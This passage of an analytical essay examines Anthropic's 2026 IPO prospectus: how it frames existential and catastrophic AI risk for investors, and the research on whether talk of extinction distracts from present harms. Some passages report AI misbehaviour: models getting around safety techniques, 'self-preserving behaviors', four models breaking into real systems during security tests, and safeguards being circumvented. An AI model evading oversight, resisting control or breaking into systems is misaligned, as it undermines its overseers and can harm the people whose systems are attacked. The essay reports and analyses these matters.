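Journalists gave different figures for the length of the risk factors, mainly because they counted different things. Reuters counted pages in the main body of the September draft. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted pages in the October version for the Associated Press. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, and ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, rounded the total to 300 pages in their October counts. Mills counted words, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compared that count with the length of the whole filing.

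| Count | Risk factors | Whole document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times, September draft | About 80 pages | 261 pages | 31% |
| Ortutay | 93 pages | 335 pages | 28% |
| Nolan | About 94 pages | Roughly 300 pages | 31% |
| ABC News | About 90 pages | Roughly 300 pages | 30% |
| Chakravorti | 69,800 words | 240,000 words | 29% |

The shares are nearly equal, and about twice that of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX devoted about 38 of the 277 main pages in its prospectus, or 14 percent, to risk factors. Meta used only 15,600 words for its risk factors when it went public as Facebook in 2012.

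Length is a poor measure of danger, though. Quantinuum came second in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, but it makes quantum computers, which hardly anyone considers an existential threat. Many of Anthropic's pages are about ordinary matters such as keeping staff, depending on a few large customers and paying for computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing closely and concludes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. Unlike most business commentators, he thinks AI may well kill everyone. A headline about 90 pages of risk can therefore mislead readers about how much Anthropic wrote about catastrophe.

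### How catastrophe becomes a business risk

The phrase about humanity comes from a long, careful sentence, which ABC News quotes in full. In it, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others, but does not say that it expects or fears a catastrophe itself. The concerns are about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", not Claude, and apply if developers fail to use appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse the systems, turn them into weapons or let them act with great autonomy.

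The sentence also gives no estimate of likelihood. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that it could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. An investor would not guess from the sentence that the chief executive's estimate was so high. One of the sentence's conditions is also less hypothetical than it sounds, because Anthropic writes elsewhere in the filing that AI systems are already becoming more autonomous and acting with less human oversight.

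A risk factor has to explain how investors could lose money, so Anthropic follows each danger through to its effect on the business. Ortutay and Nolan give several examples:

| Danger | What it could cost Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Models advance too fast for safety measures to keep up | Safety incidents, intervention by regulators, damage to its reputation |
| Any company's advanced AI causes a serious incident | A public backlash against the industry and sweeping regulation |
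| The dispute with the Pentagon over military use continues | Damage to its reputation, and delayed or lost sales |
| Communities oppose new data centers | New requirements or charges |

In the second row, the most revealing one, Anthropic warns that it could suffer even if "our own models do not cause such harm", because the public and lawmakers might punish the whole industry. This is a sound point about its finances, but it makes a disaster for other people read like a public relations problem. The warning treats a catastrophe much like a dispute over a data center, as something that could lower revenue.

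Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that the filing covers what AI could cost shareholders but leaves out how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. He finds one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". His examples of what it could cover include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker whose job labeling toxic content was traumatic.

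Those examples come from a register of AI harms that Chakravorti created, and he does not link any of them to Anthropic. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so its narrow focus does not prove indifference. His argument about the law governing Anthropic is stronger. The company is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those people. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts but not the results.

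### Mundane and existential risk in the same paragraph

Vendor explainers usually give existential risk its own heading, separate from security and errors. Anthropic often combines them. In one passage that Nolan quotes, it warns of malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, then says that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm" and that AI could concentrate wealth and power enough to destabilize relations between countries. In another, it warns that autonomous systems could do harm at scale because of "errors in objective specification" or "self-preserving behaviors". The first is the everyday fault that sent the game-playing system round in circles collecting points, and the second is what makes the machine in Bostrom's thought experiment dangerous.

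Listing the two kinds of risk together is reasonable because they overlap so much, but readers can't tell from the filing's list which dangers Anthropic thinks are likely, or how much worse one is than another.

Anthropic's insurance disclosures also mix catastrophic and everyday risks. The company warns that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) sets this beside more familiar problems: a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay for, the rising cost of insuring directors and officers, and uncapped *indemnities*, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. In *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Zeballos-Roig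 reports that the company also concedes its existing policies may not give "sufficient coverage".

Insurance works when many customers pay premiums and only a few make claims at once. A cyberattack that hit thousands of firms on the same day could break that arrangement, which is why insurers have taken notice. In *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, Sellers (2026) reported that a cyber executive at Liberty used that phrase to describe the warning. The passage on insurance only makes sense for a disaster that leaves courts, insurers and claimants in place, which human extinction would not. For a disaster they survive, the passage is more useful to an investor than the famous sentence about humanity.

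### Safety work and the pressure to compete

Anthropic tells investors that its success depends on building the best models, but also that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The September draft described frequent, overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said this work draws on the same limited funds as computing power and expensive staff. Anthropic was unsure what return its safety spending would bring, according to Reuters, and did not disclose how much it spends. It had said separately that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. That week may not be typical, and computing power is only part of the cost of safety work.

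Competition also limits how far Anthropic will slow down. It released a new model ten days after Amodei published his September essay on pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company won't adopt most of that plan on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Anthropic's models already write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model that misbehaved could damage the research meant to keep it safe. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

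On November 2, a week after the first version, Anthropic amended its filing to add a more urgent warning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that it wrote for itself, has a threshold for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Reaching it could trigger additional safety rules. This warning is easier to check than most statements in the filing because it refers to an existing definition and to the near future.

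Too much caution can also cost Anthropic money. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that the dispute could hurt its reputation and sales however it ends.

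### The offering as part of the remedy

In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they started the company largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Ortutay observes that Anthropic presents the offering as a step toward reducing the risks. This follows Anthropic's earlier reasoning that if someone is going to build very powerful AI anyway, a careful company should be among the leaders, and staying there takes enormous amounts of money.

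Under this argument, buying shares is part of the solution, much as IBM's explainers list dangers and then turn to IBM's governance software. The argument assumes that Anthropic would use the money more carefully than its competitors would, and that its presence makes them more careful rather than just faster. The Center for AI Safety's account of the race between developers is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

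Anthropic presents its governance as a partial safeguard. The cover of its prospectus describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic also lists this structure as a risk to investors, because it may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

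### How Anthropic sells the same models

Anthropic sounds more confident in its prospectus when it describes what AI can do for business than when it warns of the danger to humanity. It says in its own voice that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater effect than electricity or the internet, but it attributes the warning to unnamed people with concerns.

Anthropic opens its website for the offering more cautiously, writing that AI "could" speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well". A video for investors follows, with chapters on three business customers: the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. The video also covers safety research, in a chapter called "Frontier and safety research" that comes between one on products and one on a customer.

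Anthropic also uses safety as a selling point. In its notice of the filing, Anthropic (2026) describes its business as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", and in the draft prospectus it predicted that the market would reward trustworthy AI. Before ringing the opening bell on the first day of trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). These statements give business customers a reason to trust the product, but the same customers could read in the risk factors that the safeguards are "incomplete" and "may fail to operate as intended".

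These passages are consistent, since a company can be more careful than its competitors and still not careful enough. But a manager who sees only the sales material reads that the company is more careful, and doesn't learn that this may not be enough.

### What other AI companies tell investors

SpaceX has to follow the same disclosure rules, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was calling AI an existential threat in 2014. Its risk section is shorter, partly because it also sells rocket launches and internet access. In this more conventional filing, SpaceX tells investors that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot Grok bring a higher risk of explicit content, misinformation and damage to its reputation, and may attract regulators. These are harms from features the company chose to offer. Like Anthropic, SpaceX presents harm to other people as a risk to the company.

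OpenAI would be a closer comparison, since it competes directly with Anthropic and its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's prospectus would probably be public by the time Anthropic set its IPO price. Semafor reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's listing. Anthropic's wording makes it harder for those lawyers to leave catastrophe out of the prospectus. If they did, an unhappy shareholder could ask why a direct competitor had disclosed the same danger.

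### Candor, legal protection or brand

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", and parts of it support this reading. Anthropic could have written a boilerplate warning without saying that it may be losing the ability to measure whether its models are safe, or that it cannot be sure its safety spending will pay off. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Competitors could quote these specific admissions to potential customers.

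Mowshowitz, however, accuses Anthropic of playing the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. His best evidence is the passive wording of the main warning, in which concerns "have been raised" by mostly unnamed people. The gap between that sentence and Amodei's own estimate of 10 to 25 percent is hard to explain if Anthropic's only aim was candor.

Securities law explains the wording better. Shareholders who sue over a misleading prospectus have a much weaker case if the company described the danger that later cost them money. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) says the warning is there because securities law requires it. The law does not dictate the phrase, but Anthropic could not easily have left out catastrophe, because its chief executive had publicly warned of it for years and shareholders' lawyers could easily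 have pointed to the contrast.

US courts have also let investors sue companies that described a danger as merely possible when it had already happened. This helps explain why Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and why it discloses particular incidents. Some of this apparent candor may be a precaution against lawsuits.

The warning that helps protect Anthropic against shareholder lawsuits could also help other people sue the company. Someone injured by an AI system could use the prospectus to argue that Anthropic knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicts that lawyers will cite the phrase in court. Anthropic evidently sees the problem, since it warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". This risk is a good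 reason to attribute the warning to "concerns" and surround it with conditions.

Other commentators see the warning as part of Anthropic's brand. The State of AI, a news site unrelated to McKinsey's survey of the same name, argued in September that talk of existential risk had brought Anthropic few drawbacks and had set it apart from other labs. Such talk had also helped with recruitment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety, later quit and publicly criticized the labs. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, likewise describes a company that "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity" but is now losing allies in the safety movement.

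The brand reading fits Amodei's speech at the stock exchange better than it fits the prospectus. If Anthropic had wanted to advertise its fears, it would probably have put them on the front page of its offering website, not in a hedged sentence among 69,800 words. The State of AI distinguishes marketing claims, which a company can make with little consequence, from risk factors, for which it is legally liable. Brand may still explain why Anthropic needed the warning, since a company that had built its reputation on naming the danger could hardly omit it when it was legally required to disclose what might go wrong.

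### What the share price can and cannot show

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. According to Direct Message News, investors in the offering had bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offering price.

The first-day gain is weak evidence that investors dismissed the warning, which had been in the news for seven weeks when trading began. Any effect it had on demand should already have been in the $83 price. Investors also had much else in the filing to consider, including quarterly revenue that had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that the scope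 of the risks makes the company unusually hard to judge.

Even a perfectly informed investor might ignore the risk of extinction when choosing between shares. Suppose the investor thinks there is a probability *p* that AI kills everyone, which would make all shares worthless. If people survive, a share in Anthropic will be worth *A* and a share in a supermarket chain *S*. The expected values are (1 − *p*)*A* and (1 − *p*)*S*, so their ratio is *A*/*S* whatever *p* is. An investor who puts *p* at 25 percent and one who puts it at zero would rank the two shares the same way. Someone very worried might save less and spend more, but would have only moral reasons to avoid Anthropic in particular.

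A lesser catastrophe is different because it could lead to lawsuits or a ban that ruin Anthropic but leave the supermarket untouched. That would lower *A* but not *S*, so investors who expected it should pay less for Anthropic. Nobody can measure how much less, because nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the warning. The first day's price swings don't help either, since the stock lost about 13 percent between the opening and the close while the warning in the prospectus stayed the same.

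## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Business writers who set existential risk aside often argue that it distracts from present harms, as TechTarget's article does. This is a causal claim, so researchers can test it. If it is true, people who hear more about extinction should worry less about present harms, spend less on addressing them or do less to regulate them. Experiments have found little sign that people worry less. The evidence on spending and regulation is thinner, and critics of extinction talk have a better case there.

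### The distraction claim as an argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pieced the argument together from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
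   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their bills on future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to dispute one of the two premises. For each effect in premise 1, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

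Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of AI, and see no evidence that the fear attracted investment. ChatGPT was probably the main cause, but there is at least anecdotal evidence that warnings contributed. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, note that Sam Altman has described Eliezer Yudkowsky as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky has long argued for slowing AI down to prevent human extinction. Anthis and colleagues suggest that as a warning spreads, people may shorten "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" to "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors.

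Technology executives are prominent in the policy debate, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, and usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence about how AI companies steer discussion. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable", but responding to an embarrassing failure doesn't show what a company would rather talk about. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety problems to regulators, but a company could do that and still talk about distant dangers in public.

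In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Present harms did better in the final result, but legislators had still spent time passing the bill he vetoed.

Premise 2 assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, since worry about extinction can lead people to look at many other ways AI could go wrong. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased and abusive text from training data may help against present harms but do little about extinction. Overall, they find the claim largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper is partly a defense of an author's own side.

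The argument in business texts also needs the premise, missing from this version, that present harms deserve attention more than extinction does. Without that premise, companies shouldn't ignore talk of extinction, even if it does take attention away from present harms. If the chance of catastrophe is substantial, focusing on harms like the chatbot that misquotes fares could be the distraction. Critics tend to assume that the chance is tiny. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's 2023 editorial, quotes a Washington Post article from the following week that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". That may be right, but it is a separate claim about the size of the danger, and anyone who could prove it would have little need for the distraction claim.

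"Distraction" can also refer to attention, money or policy. People might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction. Foundations and companies might spend less on fixing it, or legislators might neglect it. One of these effects can occur without the others, because a government may act on very few risks even when the public worries about all of them.

### What five headlines do to readers

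*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main test of the attention version. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

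In the first experiment, participants then rated only AI's *capability* to cause various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately about the *likelihood* of those harms within ten years and their *impact* if they happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
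|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
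| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value under 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at that threshold would produce three or four false alarms even if no headline changed anyone's mind, so they adjusted the values upwards.

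The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, so participants evidently absorbed them. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. If the distraction claim were right, the ratings for present harms should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how much impact people expected from present harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a critic could fairly read it as a hint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But the third experiment was larger and found a slight rise on the same question. It also used a better measure, since participants rated every statement about present harms rather than one chosen at random. The fall was therefore probably due to chance, or at most a small effect that appears only under some conditions.

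People in the third experiment also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. Many may have scored both near the top of the scale, leaving no room to rate extinction higher, or may have had something milder in mind.

Another weakness of ratings as a test of distraction is that participants don't have to choose between risks. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a manager with one free hour has to choose which one to spend it on. The experiments also included rankings and a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

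Five headlines are also a very short exposure compared with months of news. In the University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, which is a more modest conclusion than the title of the article.

Longer exposure can have much larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about existential risk. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. Afterwards, 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more. But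 the audience had chosen to attend, and the reported shifts concern existential risk, so the survey doesn't show whether anyone left less worried about bias or fraud.

Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, and no similar experiment on executives seems to have been published. Executives might react differently, because a board meeting has a fixed agenda and an item on catastrophe could push out an item on data leaks. A researcher could test this by giving risk officers briefing papers with or without a page on losing control of AI, then asking them to divide a fixed budget among risks.

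Business readers mostly see lists of everyday harms, which might make them less concerned about catastrophe. For these readers, that effect would matter more than talk of extinction crowding out present harms. One of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read only about present harms, but their article gives no effect size for the change in concern about existential risk. Their data are public, so someone else could calculate it.

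### Jobs beat extinction as a call to action

People who want the public to act on AI may still do better to talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

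The researchers used *maximum difference scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw every message three or four times on average, alongside different messages, which let the researchers place all 18 on one scale.

Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last overall. Existential risk also ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

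Three messages are a small sample of the ways to present a theme. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. The messages about existential risk might also have done better with different wording. The survey took place before the 2026 incidents with AI agents, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

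The researchers, who work for a campaign group, a communications firm and a policy center, consider existential risk serious and do not oppose talk of extinction. They recommend starting with jobs and children because they hope anger about those will produce rules that also help against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They acknowledge that a campaign about children might produce only age limits for chatbots.

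This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's because the two studies examined different questions. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether reading about one danger reduces concern about another, and found that it generally doesn't. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which danger makes the better call to action, comparing them directly. Someone can worry about both extinction and job losses but sign only the petition about jobs. Both studies also suggest that the public cares strongly about present harms. If extinction messages move so few people to act, they are unlikely to be drawing many people away from campaigns about work or children.

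### How much of the news is about extinction

The best count suggests that extinction doesn't fill so much of the news that it crowds out present harms. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had the text of 42,853 articles. The language model GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of these, from 27 countries. It sorted the effects into categories that the researchers had developed by hand, and an article could fall into several.

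| Category | Share of articles with negative effects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copying |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual abuse images, violent content |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

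Existential risk appeared in roughly 1,180 articles, which is just under 3 percent of all the articles about AI and about one in 14 of those that mentioned any harm. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent compared with 6.8 percent).

These figures are approximate. When Allaham and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on 1,060 examples, the two often differed. They kept only categories where the model found at least 70 percent of the cases that people had found. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample probably lacks much of the financial press that managers read. Still, existential risk would have to be several times more common than the model found to rival jobs or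 privacy.

An average over nearly three years could still hide a surge. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with coverage from the six months after. The 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and included 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A program labeled each of these sentences with *semantic frames*, the kinds of situation its words describe. In "artists warn against AI images", for instance, the word "warn" signals a warning, with artists as the speakers and AI images as the topic. These frames are narrower than Entman's, which describe how a whole text defines a problem.

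After ChatGPT's release, the number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

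Ryazanov and colleagues give no separate figure for extinction, which would be only part of that last group. They attribute much of the increase in danger framing to specific abuses, such as fraud with AI-written emails. The total also grew so fast that vague alarm could take a larger share without reducing coverage of anything else. At these rates, articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 380. But the data end on May 31, 2023, one day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, so they miss most of the public argument that followed.

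Anthis and colleagues covered a longer period, using 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to group words with related meanings into topics. They also conducted 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023 with AI professionals, many of them managers or data scientists. They published a selection of 20 topics about AI and society, including "Existential risk" and "X-risk campaigns" as well as bias, job replacement, mental health, misinformation and hate speech. Because the researchers chose which topics to show, two out of 20 is not a measure of how much people talked about extinction.

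The interviews suggest that warnings can make some professionals stop paying attention. One described their reaction to the word "catastrophic", or anything similarly alarming, as "I switch off completely". A manager who reacts this way might ignore the rest of a report that mentions extinction, including anything it says about data leaks, but not because extinction seemed more important.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) read just three texts closely: a statement of the problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. They compared the texts' visions of the future, values, views of science and views of how much people can still change. They found that all three present the future as nearly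 fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. With one text per camp, the study can't show how common each view is.

The debate has more than two sides. In his manifesto, Andreessen treats worries about extinction and fairness alike as obstacles to progress. Enthusiasm for AI could draw attention away from both. Those who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assume that the lost attention goes to extinction.

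The distraction claim may be less common in debates than in business articles. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks what people say about AI risk into chains of reasoning. On the pessimistic side, it found one speaker who argued that speculation about a machine uprising distracts from present dangers, and six who argued that complacency and denial delay work on safety.

### Money and legislative time

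Critics of extinction talk can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that budgets and working hours are limited, even if concern isn't. A legislature that spends a month on a bill about catastrophic models has a month less for one about hiring software, whatever voters think of either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

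Funding in 2023, when the dispute was at its height, counts against the claim that talk of extinction draws money away from present harms. In August, less than three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so yearly support rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On November 1, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say how soon they would spend it.

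Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before the extinction statement. Nobody knows whether the grants would have been larger without it. The grants do show that talk of extinction did not immediately cause funding for its critics to collapse. But a few grants from one year can't show what has happened since or how companies divide their own budgets.

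Public interest in present harms also held up, according to an analysis of Google searches that Swoboda and colleagues cite. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 of a standard deviation and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis used a simple model that could easily have missed other causes, and many people search for copyright for reasons unrelated to AI.

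The critics have better evidence from Britain about policy. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is reasonable, but people with present problems still need someone else to deal with them.

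*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Its committee would not rule out a catastrophe, however, and noted the lack of early warning signs. The article also objects on grounds of fairness that wealthy people in rich countries may worry about future suffering while ignoring what people in poorer countries already suffer. The average level of concern among Americans and Britons doesn't show whether this is true.

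In the United States, efforts to address extinction risk and present harms have often advanced together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Partly because of such examples, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing hype about AI, no longer believes that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He thinks the evidence has gone against that argument for both individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. He says the safety and ethics coalitions have benefited from each other, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

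Some remedies, such as independent audits, address both extinction risk and present harms, which also weakens the argument from scarcity. Even where the remedies differ, the money for work on extinction might not be taken from work on bias.

Most companies spend so little time on catastrophic risk that it is very unlikely to keep them from fixing present problems, such as a faulty chatbot. Catastrophe is almost absent from annual reports and from McKinsey's and Deloitte's surveys. The claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms is more plausible for governments and for the few companies that employ people to work on catastrophic risk.

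Governments can also focus on neither danger. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both the reporting rule for the largest models and the provisions on bias and job losses. Oldenburg and Papyshev say the replacement order treats AI as a race for national leadership.

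## Why the authors write this way

Most business writers focus on errors, leaks and lawsuits, while the leaders of some frontier labs warn about extinction. People on each side accuse the other of commercial motives. Motives are easy to invent after the fact, so it helps to ask what each suspected motive predicts and whether a more innocent explanation predicts the same thing.

### Five explanations for the focus on everyday risk

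Business writers could have any of five reasons for stressing mundane risk, and one writer can have several at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| They name risks for which they sell a remedy | A company's list of risks follows its product catalogue and changes with it |
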